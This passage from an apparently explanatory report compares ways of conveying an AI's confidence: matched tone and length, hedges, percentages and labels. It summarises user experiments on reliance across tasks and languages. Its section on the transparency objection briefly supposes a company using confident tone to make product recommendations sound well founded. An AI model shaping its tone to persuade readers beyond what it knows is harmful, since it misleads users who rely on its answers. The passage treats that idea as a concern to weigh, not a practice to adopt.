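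"Conveying" confidence can include tone and length, but neither document specifies how long or how firm an answer should be at a given level of confidence. The guidelines describe what developers want, but a reward fitted to raters' choices may favour something else. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found no measurements of how the correction changed the trained model's confidence.

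## Implicit style compared with stating confidence openly

A system with a good confidence score can match the style of its answers to the score or state the score directly, as in "I'm about 70% sure." Most experiments on conveying confidence have tested such statements, so style matching has to show some advantage over them.

### The case for each

Readers don't need to understand probabilities to find a short, tentative answer less convincing than a full, firm one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* that even experts often misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty. But implicit style has this advantage only over percentages, since "I'm not sure" requires no arithmetic either.

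Style can also convey confidence without an extra sentence, and it affects people who skip disclaimers. The major chatbots all warn users that they can make mistakes, but users often accept wrong answers without checking, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) notes. Comparing style with these warnings is slightly unfair to explicit statements, because a warning under every answer gives no information about which answers to doubt. A statement that varied with the model's confidence would give people that information if they read it.

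The main argument for stating confidence explicitly is that readers can check it. Someone who keeps 100 answers marked "70%" can count how many were right, and if only 50 were, the marks are too high. Readers can't check tone this way because it gives no stated value to compare with the result. They can also dispute an explicit statement, or quote it when they pass the answer on.

An open statement of confidence can also identify the doubtful part of a long answer, as in "I'm sure of the year but not of what the inquiry found." *U-Lens* (2026) treats handling uncertainty in a long answer as a continuous task for readers, who have to locate the uncertainty, evaluate it and decide what to do about it. A short answer can sound very sure, and stating the confidence prevents this, as in "1879, though I'm only 60% sure."

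Explicit statements can take the form of words or numbers, and these differ in how much information they contain. Tao and colleagues asked models to hedge when unsure, converted the hedges into scores, and compared them with confidence numbers that the same models reported. These are the results for two of the models on three sets of factual questions:

| Model and questions | ECE, hedges | ECE, numbers | AUC, hedges | AUC, numbers |
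|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SimpleQA | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, NQ-Open | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, PopQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In all six cases, the stated numbers ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as the hedges did, though the hedges were better calibrated in four. Developers can correct poor calibration afterwards, so the numbers seem more useful as a starting point. But a small model scored the hedges, and people may get less information from either hedges or numbers.

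### Hedges in medical answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether hedges help people who can look things up. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge in place of "Yes" or "No". The hedges were in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

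| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly changed all four measures compared with unhedged answers. The impersonal ones mostly had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. (The 58.4% for people without AI is how often they happened to reach the same answer.)

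The gain in accuracy can't have come from information in the hedges, because their placement was random. People who saw first-person hedges were right on 75.7% of the questions where the AI hedged and 73.6% of those where it didn't. Both figures are about ten points higher than in the group that saw no hedges. So the hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, much as a uniformly humbler style might. This wouldn't have helped a reader who doesn't check the answers, but participants could use the internet, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

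The experiment is evidence about explicit statements of confidence. One small complication is that the hedge replaced a blunt "Yes" or "No", so the answer also lost an implicit cue.

### Percentages, labels and sentences

A much larger experiment compared several ways of stating confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, and others saw it with icons for its sources. The rest saw an indicator of high or low confidence in one of four forms:

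- a label below the answer, with a link to learn more;
- the same label in a more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", or a warning that few sources give the same instructions.

All four indicators are explicit statements, although the last also refers to evidence. The researchers paired high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so the indicators did not help to identify the right answers.

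People rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, a difference of about 4% of the scale. The form of the indicator made no significant difference to this rating, but trust was slightly higher with the plain label than with the percentage. After participants learned whether the answer was right, this difference in trust disappeared, and correctness had by far the largest effect.

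Confidence may have had only a small effect because people saw one screenshot and had no decision to make, which gave them little reason to study the indicator. The rest of the text also stayed equally firm, and this confident style may have outweighed the warning. In the version with a low-confidence sentence, the plant advice still ended with "That's it!", followed by a suggestion to double-check.

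Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones, with right and wrong answers combined. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be safer. But high confidence had made people more favourable at the start, so part of the larger fall may just be people losing that initial favour.

### Is a medium level of uncertainty best?

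Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model that stated high, medium or low uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were all better with medium uncertainty than with high or low, regardless of how accurate the help was. If this holds more generally, matching an answer's tone to the model's confidence could be a mistake.

This is an argument against using extreme wording very often. It is weaker evidence against matching, because the study compared levels of uncertainty between groups and didn't test whether people benefit when the level varies between answers with the model's confidence. Guessing words from a clue also differs from asking for a fact. A tentative suggestion can prompt a player to think of alternatives, but someone asking about an unfamiliar bridge has none to consider. Xu and colleagues recommend putting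 accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

### Differences between readers

Explicit statements are less open to misreading than tone, but readers still disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, all under 30, about what a chatbot's confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

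Small changes in wording also affect whether people rely on an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on capital cities, people relied on 52% of the replies that opened with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that opened with "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would expect such a large difference, though each figure comes from only about 25 people.

Language is another source of variation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Each person saw the openings of 30 replies to hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, with explicit confidence markers such as "I think it's". For each one, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong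 when it used strong wording on exam questions in each language.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The product estimates the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong and that a reader would accept. It is highest in Japanese, though strongly worded answers are also less common there. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59% of its markers in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English. But the same people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging is normal politeness in Japanese and so is a weaker sign of doubt.

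A style tuned on one group of readers can mislead another. Suppose a system writes half of its answers firmly and half tentatively, and that 90% of the firm answers and 50% of the tentative ones are right. The developers tuned it on readers who are 90% confident in the firm answers and 50% confident in the tentative ones, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. Other readers, used to polite hedging, might be 95% confident in the firm answers and 75% confident in the tentative ones. Their average gap is (5 + 25)/2, or 15 percentage points.

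Both groups would still have an AUC of 0.74, because they rank the styles in the same order. But readers who reverse the order, for example because they associate short answers with expertise, would have an AUC of 0.26 and would do better to ignore the style. A percentage largely avoids this risk, since hardly anyone will take 50% to mean more confidence than 90%. However, the interviews suggest that it doesn't remove the differences in calibration.

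Developers would at least have to test a style separately on each main group of users, though readers within a group can differ too, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did. Developers could also adapt the style to a user's reactions over time, but someone who asks only one question gives them no reactions to learn from.

### When the user sets the style

Users often tell a chatbot how to write, and if one asks for one-sentence answers, the chatbot can no longer use length to show how confident it is. In the example, a reader who has learned that short answers are doubtful might assign all of them a confidence of 0.5. Well-founded answers would then seem unreliable, and the AUC would fall to 0.5. A reader who hasn't learned what short answers mean might take every answer as equally sure.

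The instruction "Write formally" is less drastic but affects tone in a similar way. A formal version of "1879, going by the date of the storm" might be "The collapse occurred in 1879." This removes both the loose phrasing that made the answer sound like an inference and the reason for doubt. Requests for a table, a list of dates or text to paste into an essay leave even less room for tone.

An explicit statement of confidence fits most of these formats. "1879 (about 70% sure)" is short, and a table can have a column for confidence. Style instructions can still lead a model to leave the statement out, because a model told to be brief might drop the hedge first, and a user may forbid caveats altogether. The experiments described so far do not measure how often either happens.

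A system could deal with this by checking which cues the user's instructions leave free. If the user fixes the length, it could vary the tone more, and if the user fixes both length and tone, it could add a short statement of confidence. But changing the method mid-conversation could mislead readers, who may see a percentage on one answer and assume that the answers without one are certain.

### When another model rewrites the answer

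The same loss can occur when a second model summarises the answer. Suppose one model researches the dates of several bridge disasters, writing a full paragraph where it is confident and a single tentative line where it isn't. A second model turns the results into a list with one line per bridge. Nothing in the text indicates that length signalled confidence, so the second model will probably treat the differences as clutter.

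Losing even part of the signal makes the rest less reliable. Suppose there are 20 answers in the earlier example, ten firm and ten tentative. If the summary makes four of the tentative ones sound firm, and two of those four are right, then 9 + 2 = 11 of the 14 firm answers are right. That is 79%, but readers still expect 90%. The AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.64.

Explicit statements preserve confidence better than implicit style only if the second model copies them faithfully. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested a closely related task, in which a model puts another model's prediction into words. They created 100 artificial predictions, each a Beta distribution with a known mode (its most likely value) and concentration around it. Nine language models received samples from each distribution and chose from seven phrases for the likelihood of the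 event, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and from another seven for how certain the prediction itself was.

The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values and penalized it for leaving phrases unused. The paper calls this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination because it depends on the ranking of the phrases.

| Model | Likelihood of the event | Certainty of the prediction |
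|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |

GPT-5.4 also chose phrases that closely matched the probabilities experts assign to them, with an average error of 0.08. Most of the other models had errors between 0.24 and 0.41 and tended to overstate the likelihood. None of the models described the certainty of the prediction well. They used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the distribution. A different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's score for certainty to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

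Giving the models the mode and concentration directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words. The task involved no summarising, and real summaries could lose more because the model also has to decide what to keep. A simple precaution is to pass the confidence score as a number separate from the summary and let the last model in the chain choose the style or statement.

### The transparency objection

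Even if style matching works, someone might object that a carefully chosen tone changes what readers believe without their noticing, so they can't weigh it and disagree as they could with an explicit statement of confidence. A company could also use the same technique to make its product recommendations sound well founded, and readers would have no way to tell whether the tone reflected the model's confidence.

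The usual reply is that default style already influences readers in this way, but less accurately. Every answer has some length and tone, so a system cannot avoid having a style. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. When a model writes plainly regardless of its confidence, readers will therefore believe its errors as well as its correct answers. If readers will respond to style anyway, it seems better for the style to convey accurate information about the model's confidence.

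This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the default is neutral. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because a designed influence needs more justification than an accidental one. The developers could address much of the remaining concern by telling users that the system writes more fully and firmly when it is more confident. Honest matching should still work with this disclosure, and may work better, because users would know what to look for. A firm tone used to sell something would probably be less persuasive. But many users won't read the notice, and those who do can't verify from a single answer that the developers kept their word. To check that, outsiders would have to compare the style of many answers with their accuracy.

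Readers may not use their own judgment even when an AI states its confidence openly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared uncertainty shown at the level of tokens, relations and the whole output. Showing token-level uncertainty increased people's agreement with the AI. Showing relation-level uncertainty reduced how often they searched the internet or checked the links provided, so they relied on the uncertainty cues instead of looking for evidence. Confidence conveyed through style could also discourage checking, and readers would be less able to explain why they didn't check.

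### Using both, and testing them against each other

A system can also match its style to its confidence and state that confidence openly. If both come from the same score, the statement makes the style easier to interpret, and one may remain if a user's instruction or a summary removes the other.

The danger is that they disagree. Suppose a reader gives a stated percentage twice as much weight as the impression from style. A doubtful answer with a stated confidence of 0.6, written in a firm style that suggests 0.9, leaves the reader at

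$$\frac{2\times0.6+0.9}{3}=0.7$$

The reader is overconfident by 0.1 even though the stated number is accurate. This is likely to happen whenever developers add a percentage to the answers of a model that writes everything firmly. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised human confidence even though the opening statements were the same, which suggests that readers combine stated confidence with style. If the two repeatedly contradict each other, readers might also dismiss the statement as a formality. Developers who prefer to state confidence openly therefore still have a reason to control style.

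None of the experiments described here directly compares matched style with an open statement of confidence. Warren and colleagues compared two explicit forms, sentences and percentages, neither of which followed the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' matched explanations all included an open statement, and UC Irvine's summary accordingly credits the benefit to "uncertainty phrasing".

A direct comparison would need four groups of readers judging the same answers, with the same underlying confidence scores. The first group would read answers in a uniform style with no stated confidence, and the second would read the same style with a stated percentage. The third would read answers whose style matches the model's confidence, without hedges or numbers, and the fourth would get both the matched style and the percentage. Researchers could then compare ECE and AUC across the groups,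 and repeat the test asking the model for one-sentence answers to see how much of each signal remains.
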